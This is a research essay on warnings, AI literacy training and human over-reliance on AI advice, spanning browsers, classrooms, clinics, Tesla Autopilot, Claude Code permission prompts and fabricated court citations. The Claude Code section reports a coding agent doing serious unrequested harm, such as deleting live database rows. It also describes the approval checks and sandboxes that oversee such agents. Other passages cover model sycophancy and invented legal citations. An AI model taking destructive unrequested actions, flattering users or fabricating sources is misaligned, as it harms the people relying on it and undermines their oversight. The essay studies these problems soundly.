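Google has since designed a new warning to appear rarely. Chrome now requires the user's permission before it opens an unencrypted connection to a public website. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) report in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Google extended this default to all users in October 2026. The warning would have appeared constantly in 2015, when only 30 to 45% of page loads in Chrome used encryption, but by about 2020 the share was 95 to 99%.

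Warnings on even a few per cent of page loads would interrupt people often. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chrome does not keep warning people about a site they visit regularly, and that its default setting excludes private addresses, such as those on a home or office network. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. These figures don't measure how many people obey the warnings or how many attacks the warnings prevent.

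Software can sometimes remove a danger without asking the user. In 2013, if an otherwise harmless page loaded an advertisement from a malicious site, Firefox blocked the advertisement without a warning and showed the rest of the page. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied from 11% to 25% from week to week, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its average. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users sometimes disbelieved the warnings because they trusted the site they were visiting.

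A block that users cannot click through works whether or not they are paying attention. In 2013, 20% of Chrome's SSL warnings could not be bypassed, compared with 1% of Firefox's. But a mistaken block shuts everyone out of a legitimate site, including people who know it is safe. Both browsers let users bypass even malware and phishing warnings, because Google's list of such sites is occasionally wrong.

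## Experiments with people who use AI

A browser can warn people about a particular site, but a chatbot often gives a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. Its users have to decide for themselves which answers to trust, and they can go wrong in two ways:

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Good decision |

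Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Schools and employers hope to reduce both by teaching AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. As with phishing, a lesson that only makes people more suspicious will reduce one mistake but increase the other.

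### A text about ChatGPT's limits

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson with final-year high school students in Estonia. Some students, chosen at random, got a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of real mistakes. The others read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. All the students then got eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of these answers were wrong, and for each puzzle students could use ChatGPT's answer or choose from four others.

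| | General introduction | Text on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 17 | 19 |
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Good decisions overall | 62.5% | 57.2% |

Across both groups, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The text about ChatGPT's limits did not significantly reduce over-reliance, but it significantly increased under-reliance, nearly doubling it. Students who read only the introduction accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 14 points among those who read about the limits, so the text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors.

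Puppart and Aru doubt that general distrust explains the result, because distrust should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall by seven points, and the trial was far too small to tell whether that was chance. The 95% interval runs from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise, and detecting a seven-point fall reliably would take about 260 students per group. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who read the text on limits in under 30 seconds. This removed inattentive people from only one group, which probably makes the text look more effective than it was.

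Even when students rejected a wrong answer, they usually didn't find the right one. They found it in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A lesson that taught them to spot every error would still have left them with many puzzles they couldn't solve.

Whether extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If w is the share of advice that is wrong, a lesson reduces the total number of mistakes only when

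w × fall in over-reliance > (1 − w) × rise in under-reliance

Suppose ChatGPT had been wrong 10% of the time instead of half the time, and the text had changed the students' behaviour by the same amounts. Per 100 answers, the text would have prevented 0.7 cases of over-reliance (0.10 × 7.2) and caused 16 of under-reliance (0.90 × 17.7). It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 22 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. That could be true if the question were about a drug dose, but it is very unlikely for a maths puzzle.

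Some earlier experiments had better results. Puppart and Aru cite one from 2021 in which a short text warning people that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In another, from 2023, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. A warning about unfamiliar data may work better than a general list of flaws because it tells people when to be suspicious.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, taught Australian adults a similar distinction, between health questions that are fairly safe to ask ChatGPT and riskier ones. Their short animation and set of images reduced people's intention to ask the riskier questions but not the safer ones. However, the trial measured only what people said they would do, which is a weak substitute for measuring what they do.

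### A two-hour workshop in a French school

Pupils may need practice as well as information. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied a workshop for 13- to 15-year-olds. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, then practised judging answers and rewriting prompts on topics unrelated to the later test.

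Two days later, both these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 76 | 40 |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
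| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

This is closer to what a good lesson should do. Workshop pupils were warier of poor prompts, but the small difference for good prompts was not significant. They also asked twice as many follow-up questions, and their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly matched prompt quality more closely.

It is less clear whether they got better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Their sensitivity (d′, the measure from the phishing studies) was 0.53, against 0.28 for the other pupils, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rejecting a poor prompt is also different from rejecting a wrong answer.

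Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable rather than random assignment, and Clerc and colleagues had no measure of the pupils' ability in science. Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended, missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. A one-point difference in the final score could easily come from a stronger class or from which pupils were absent. The gap in follow-up questions is harder to explain that way because it is so large.

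Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their knowledge and views of AI did not correlate with their scores (r = 0.01). This is a problem for programmes that rely on such answers. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), for example, assesses workshops in three schools by comparing pupils' self-reported knowledge and confidence before and after. Those pupils may have learned a lot, but the survey can't show whether they now use AI more carefully.

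Better prompting does not remove all errors either, because some start with the user. Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested lessons in AI literacy and prompting on a ranking task. After the lessons, the AI was less likely to repeat users' wrong rankings back to them. But users' mistakes still appeared in its advice, and when they did, the users' final answers were worse. These users may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

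### Physicians shown flawed advice

The longest training in these experiments was a 20-hour course for physicians in Pakistan. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed the course.

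Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

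The average understates the effect on the cases with flawed advice, which were only half of the total. If performance on the other cases did not change, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

The trial is good evidence that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. But it doesn't show how much the training helped, because all the physicians had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the training as well as the errors.

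Knowing the subject helps somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76% of the online group's. Some of these answers would have been wrong without AI too, but a control group that saw no suggestions made fewer such mistakes.

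### AI literacy and self-assessment

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) found that people with higher AI literacy were less accurate at judging how well they had done on a task with AI. In the study, 246 people used AI to help them solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they overestimated their score by four points.

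Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published version, which covers two experiments with about 500 people. Participants could earn extra money by estimating their performance correctly, so they had a reason to be honest. Most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and many pasted in the question and accepted the AI's answer.

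The researchers measured AI literacy but did not teach it, so the result doesn't show that lessons cause overconfidence. Aalto University describes the overconfident users as people who "considered themselves more AI literate". People who rate their knowledge of AI highly may also rate their test score highly, which could produce the correlation by itself. Still, the skid courses in Norway show that confidence can grow when skill doesn't, so a test of any AI course should measure both.

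Feedback may not help people judge their own performance more accurately. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people, some of whom got feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking. The feedback did not make them significantly better at predicting their score on a final test. On average, people in every group underestimated their scores, so AI users are not always overconfident.

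### Disclaimers, expressions of doubt and sources

A disclaimer takes a second or two to read, far less time than a course. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three cases, each deliberately ambiguous between two possible diagnoses, then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the one they hadn't chosen was correct. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

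"Fail" is a little strong, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or doubled them. The students ignored most of the advice, so there was little switching for a warning to prevent. Since the cases had no clearly right answer, the trial also can't show whether students relied on the advice too much or too little.

Other studies of general warnings have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru cite *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) as evidence that reminders to verify an AI's answers reduce both mistakes. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed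 AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a lesson that lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of its false claims on their reasoning. Lower trust is therefore a poor measure of how well people resist an AI's errors.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, showed 60 Chinese high school students social media posts with or without AI labels. A simple label made the students trust and share news posts less, but trust AI-run accounts more.

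A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help users identify the wrong ones, but expressions of doubt can if the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and that the model expresses doubt about 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 20 will find eight of the 10 errors. If the model expressed doubt at random, checking 20 answers would find only two errors on average. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which first-person expressions of uncertainty made people rely less on a model's answers. Less reliance is an improvement only if people keep accepting the right answers.

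Sources can help because the user can check them. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which explanations increased reliance in general, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, found that citations could also mislead. The physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. The table shows what they did when their answers differed from the model's.

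| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

Citations were associated with less under-reliance but much more over-reliance. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer, so some may have decided that it did because they already believed the answer. Even so, citations did not protect them from over-reliance. The physicians still did better with the model than without it, because it was usually right.

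### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make users think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by having them give their own answer before they see the AI's, or by making them wait. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which such designs reduced over-reliance. The designs that reduced it most were often the ones people found most frustrating. An employer can require staff to use a frustrating tool, but people using a chatbot at home can switch to another one.

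*Who Does What?* (2026), however, cites research in which forcing functions worsened automation bias (uncritical acceptance of a machine's suggestions). It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, the same problem browser makers have with frequent warnings.

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians were particularly susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early. But the order may matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which clinicians got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and clinicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

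People who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it. The medical students in the disclaimer trial answered first and then switched only about 15% of the time, although the cases were ambiguous and they had little reason to be confident. With a more accurate adviser, they would miss a lot of good advice by switching so rarely. A sycophantic chatbot may also repeat a user's own answer back as advice, so it would be safer to write the answer down outside the chat.

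The Estonian students' decision times suggest a similar trade-off. Those who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent longer on right answers rejected more of them (0.35). These correlations don't show that slowing people down would have either effect, because a student who already distrusted an answer would probably spend time working through the puzzle before rejecting it.

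If people accept wrong answers because checking is tedious, paying them to be right should help. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that researchers chose because it was usually wrong on the questions. People with access to the model got 9% right, or 16% with a financial incentive, while people without AI got 27%. The incentive closed about two-fifths of the gap, so effort matters, but people who are trying hard can still trust wrong advice.

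### Guidance in a university course

The most encouraging field evidence comes from teaching people how to study with AI. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials in an econometrics course at a Chilean university, where students could use a chatbot built from ten semesters of course materials.

Before the midterm exam, Gallegos sent some students three emails encouraging them to use the chatbot. Use rose by 11 percentage points, but scores rose by only 0.7 points out of 100, which was not significant. Before the final exam, a new random selection of students got three emails on how to use it. The emails suggested asking for step-by-step tutoring, provided prompts for generating practice questions, and told students to verify the answers.

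Scores on the final exam rose by 3.5 points (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 6.6), and the share of students who passed rose by 13 percentage points, from 65%. The gains came from questions that required students to write out their reasoning, while scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. This is a large effect for three emails, and exam results matter to students, unlike results on a laboratory puzzle.

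Gallegos's conclusion that guidance matters more than adoption is plausible, but the two trials do not establish it. The interval for the midterm runs from 3.4 points lower to 4.9 points higher, so encouragement alone could have worked just as well. Students also had more reason to act on advice before the final, because it decided whether they could continue to the master's stage.

About a third of the control group reported seeing the guidance, often because other students had shared it, so the effect of reading it may be larger than the trial measured. Some of the benefit might have come from doing more practice questions, which helps with any exam, with or without AI. The trial did not measure whether students got better at rejecting wrong answers.

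A larger experiment, due to end on 18 December 2026, could distinguish between some of these explanations. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot* (Keskar, 2026) describes a registered trial of up to 1,000 students, who get no AI, AI alone, AI with a ten-minute training video, or AI with the video and a bonus for good prompts. All the students then take an exam without AI.

### Real errors and longer use

In the Estonian and Pakistani experiments, the researchers deliberately made half of the advice wrong. Real systems can be far more accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120 readings, pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. That is 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong and 0.2% of all readings. In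 another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

These rates are far below the 52% in Estonia, probably because the pathologists were experts doing familiar work. When the AI is accurate, under-reliance can become the more common mistake, since there is more good advice to reject. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of quizzes taken with ChatGPT, found that students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, and followed an incorrect one in about 4%. A lesson that made these students more suspicious of ChatGPT could easily have lowered their scores.

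Rare errors may also be harder to catch. A pathologist who sees one wrong prediction in 44 has little reason to stay alert, much like someone whose browser warnings are nearly all false. None of the lessons above lasted long enough to test whether training keeps people alert through weeks of correct answers. Most of them used versions of GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. Better models probably make fewer and less obvious errors, so teaching people to look for the old ones may not help much.

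The follow-up periods were short too. The Estonian students were tested straight after reading and the French pupils two days later, whereas the benefits of phishing training often fade within months. One longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), tested over four weeks whether talking to an AI helped people identify false claims. They were more accurate while they had the AI, but their accuracy without it fell over the four weeks.

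Using AI may weaken the skills that people need to check it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people an AI assistant for fraction problems and then took it away. In the second experiment, with 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the remaining problems, while those who had worked alone solved 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%. Participants had little at stake and only about ten minutes with the AI, so the drop may partly reflect lost motivation.

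*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most experiments on over-reliance use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. But much everyday use of AI involves drafting text or making plans, where an answer can be partly right. The medical studies come closest to measuring harm, though they count wrong diagnoses rather than injuries to patients.

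## Records from systems that depend on a supervising user

Records of products in daily use cover far more people than the experiments with AI users, span years, and include real crashes, lost data and fines. But investigators, companies and courts keep them for their own purposes, so the records seldom include a comparison group. The records of partly automated cars, AI coding agents and court filings drafted with AI are useful here because in all three a person is responsible for catching the system's mistakes.

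### Cars that steer under supervision

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which steers the car. It is a "Level 2" system, meaning that it controls steering and speed but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla has long maintained that Autopilot needs a fully attentive driver, according to The Washington Times (2024), while safety regulators say the company's advertising has misled customers. If the regulators are right, Tesla has given owners conflicting messages about how much attention Autopilot needs.

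NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. According to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators analysed crashes, tested cars and studied how Tesla kept drivers engaged. They found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. The agency concluded in its *EA22002 Close Resume* that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances too weak for a system that needs constant supervision.

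Tesla had already recalled all its American cars with Autopilot in December 2023. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* quotes the recall notice, in which Tesla accepted that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla changed the software rather than offering drivers a course, adding checks on the driver's attention and a lockout. Drivers who repeatedly fail to show they are paying attention eventually lose the use of Autosteer, according to Teslarati, a website that covers the company.

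NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as fixed by the software update. In the Driver2020 trial, at most 16% of young drivers engaged with any voluntary aid. A safety measure delivered as a download can reach drivers who aren't interested in safety, but it still has to work.

NHTSA doubted that Tesla's recall had fixed Autopilot's faults, and in April 2024 it opened a second inquiry, this time into the fix. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that cars with the new software had been in at least 20 crashes by then. About two million cars had Autopilot, but without knowing how far they drove with it switched on, or how many crashes to expect under the old software, nobody can tell whether 20 crashes is a failure or an improvement.

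NHTSA's own test is more informative. The agency compared the old and new software when the driver-monitoring camera had no clear view, and found no difference in when the warnings began. This is direct evidence that the update left one weakness in place, but it doesn't show how well the new warnings or the lockout work when the camera can see the driver.

#### What the crash files leave open

The lockout arrived in the same update as other changes, so researchers would need to separate its effect from theirs to know whether it prevents crashes. Tesla could have sent the lockout to a randomly chosen half of its cars a few months before the other half. With a million cars in each group, this would have allowed a useful comparison of even fairly rare crashes, at almost no extra cost.

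The files also can't show whether drivers become less attentive with experience. An investigator who finds that a driver wasn't watching the road usually doesn't know whether that driver was more careful in the first week. If attention falls, the driver may be bored, may have stopped noticing the alerts (habituation), or may have decided that the car steers well enough to allow a glance at the phone (risk compensation). The files also can't show whether lessons for new owners would help, because nobody assigned some owners to take a lesson and others to go without. A study could address both questions by giving a random half of new owners a lesson, then filming all of them from their first day with the system.

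Investigators sometimes lack basic facts about a crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted from the reports why the cars were standing still, so outsiders can't judge whether an alert driver could have got the car moving in time or whether the software gave the driver no chance to do so.

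#### The position in late 2026

Inattentive drivers are still a political issue in the United States almost three years after the recall. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on the misuse of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. Drivers who have fallen asleep cannot apply anything they were taught.

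*Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs* (Hilotin) reports that Tesla issued a recall in China in August 2026 to add driver monitoring inside the cabin, so that drivers have to look at the road and not just keep their hands on the wheel. Hands on the wheel are a poor surrogate for attention because a person can hold the wheel while reading a message. Eyes on the road are a better surrogate, though people can also stare ahead while thinking about something else.

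### Coding agents that ask permission

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026 it relied by default on approval prompts, which are requests for a user's permission before an AI agent takes an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users had to approve every file change and every command. The company called this a safe default, but its safety depends on users reading the prompts.

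Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on whether they do. Users approved 97% of the prompts. Press accounts of an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. The difference doesn't show that people became less careful, because the agent may have been asking about safer actions or different people may have been using it.

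A high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully users review commands. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who rejects only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them all, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. Users who reject 3% would be rejecting at least 29 harmless commands for each dangerous one, perhaps because they wanted the agent to do something else.

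Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting a larger task, and takes the contrast with single commands as a sign that users approve those by reflex. That is plausible, but people have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan can still describe the wrong feature. The 39% rejection rate does show that many users read what the agent writes when it contains a decision that interests them.

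#### One dangerous command

A better test is to show people a command that they ought to reject. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different.)

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The 95% interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance can't explain the poor result. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

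That decline looks like habituation, though it could have other causes. Testers who had reached 50 prompts had been working for longer and may have been tired. They may also have been faster clickers, who get through more prompts in the same time. To separate these explanations, the vendor would have had to decide at random when each tester saw the dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. Habituation within a session can only be part of the problem, because five out of six people missed the command even early on.

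The students in the app-permission experiment did far better than the testers, rejecting at least 55% of forbidden apps. But the students knew what to reject and saw forbidden apps often, while the testers had no list and saw only one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Approval prompts at work are much more like what the testers saw.

The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than they would be with their own files. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with a feature that lets the agent work longer without interruption. Even so, if programmers at work caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss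 more than half of them.

If a programmer answers 100 prompts a day on 250 working days a year, and one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, the programmer would see 25 dangerous commands a year. At the testers' average rate, the programmer would stop three or four of them and approve the rest. The one-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration, because Anthropic gives no figure for how often the agent proposes something dangerous in ordinary use.

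#### Users who stop the prompts

Many users have arranged to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were very broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

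The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. Someone who turns the prompts off because they are tiresome drops out of the figure and no longer reviews anything. An approval rate could therefore stay the same, or even fall, while people review fewer commands.

The closest thing to a record of harm comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Because flagged sessions are suspicious to begin with, the share across all sessions must be lower, possibly much lower. Still, an agent can do serious harm even when the user is in a position to approve every step.

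#### What replaced the prompts

From 14 August 2026, an automated check replaced most prompts by default for individual users and small teams. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. For high-stakes changes, such as those to a company's live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

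This could improve human review as well as replace it. A programmer who sees three prompts a day, all about something unusual, has more reason to read each one than a programmer who sees 100, just as fewer false alarms make browser warnings more believable. The testers did better when they had seen fewer prompts, which gives this some support. But 17% is a low starting point, and nobody has yet published a test of how well people judge the few prompts that remain.

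A restricted environment, or sandbox, also reduces the need to ask, because the agent can't reach anything it could badly damage. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure it for each new capability. An agent that only edits files in one folder might rarely need to ask, but one that has to use the internet or a company's servers will keep needing access that the sandbox blocks.

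Anthropic's figures describe sessions and all users together. They don't track individuals as they gain experience, so they can't show whether users become careless or learn which prompts deserve attention. The two can look the same in the data, because an expert who recognises a safe command at a glance approves it as quickly as someone who hasn't read it.

### Invented citations in court filings

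Lawyers had a duty to check their sources long before AI. In most courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, or quotations from real ones, and a reader can't identify the inventions from the text alone because an invented citation has the same form as a real one. Checking is simple in principle, since the lawyer only has to look up the decision and read it.

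The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, and the case became widely known among lawyers.

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. The total has grown quickly:

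| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| April 2026 | More than 1,200 | OPB |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

About 90% of the first 712 decisions dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The surge came two years after *Mata*, when lawyers had already received many warnings. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite courts' standing orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

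Penalties rose too. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs in March 2026, possibly a record for a federal court. California's Senate also passed a bill that would require lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify anything AI produces for them, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

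#### The fall in 2026

The total can only go up, so the number of new cases is a better guide to the trend. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth quarter up to 23 November.

The last figure makes the fall look steeper than it is, because the quarter had more than five weeks left. At the same pace, it would end with about 200 cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,622 between late December 2025 and late November 2026. If both cover the same kinds of cases, about 230 of the additions were older decisions that Charlotin had not found before. The counts for recent quarters will probably also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, though the third quarter would need about 90 more cases to match the first.

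Courts can also take months to rule on a filing, so a fall in decisions in the autumn may reflect what people filed in the spring.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found a less steady improvement. Early versions of GPT-4o invented legal citations far less often than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 invented them significantly more often again, at a rate of 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Several generations of models have followed GPT-5.1, so these results are only weak evidence against Charlotin's explanation for late 2026.

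Sanctions and publicity could also have contributed. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could help identify the cause. People who represent themselves account for most of the cases, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). They don't take professional courses and rarely read ethics opinions, but they use many of the same chatbots. If the number of cases fell equally in both groups, better tools would be the more likely cause. If it fell mainly among lawyers, training and sanctions probably contributed more.

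#### A count without a denominator

Neither the rise nor the fall shows how often people who use AI fail to check its work. For that, one needs a rate:

rate = filings with invented citations ÷ all filings prepared with AI

Suppose people prepare 100,000 filings with AI in one year, and 100 contain invented citations. The next year they prepare 300,000, and 200 contain them. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500. Journalists who looked only at the count would report that the problem had doubled, even though users had become more careful or the tools more accurate.

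Nobody knows the denominator, but it has almost certainly grown. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of 4.6 million US federal civil cases, found that the share of non-prisoner cases filed without a lawyer rose from a steady 11% or so to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. One in five complaints now contains text written by AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, which covers the same research. Law firms also use AI more. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

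If AI use kept growing through 2026 while the number of cases fell, the error rate must have fallen faster than the count, provided that courts were still catching and writing about the same share of errors. That is a large assumption, because the database includes a case only when a court addresses the use of AI in more than a passing remark. Even if users' behavior did not change, the count could fall if judges who are tired of the subject ignored false citations, or rise if opponents found more of them with citation-checking software.

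#### Firms that had trained their lawyers

Two cases from 2026 involve firms that had followed the usual guidance on AI. Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, required its lawyers to complete two training modules before they got access to AI tools, and it tracked who had finished, as Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports. In the modules, the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. The firm still filed a motion in a bankruptcy case with invented citations and misquoted authorities. A second review inside the firm also missed the errors, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports, and another law firm pointed them out.

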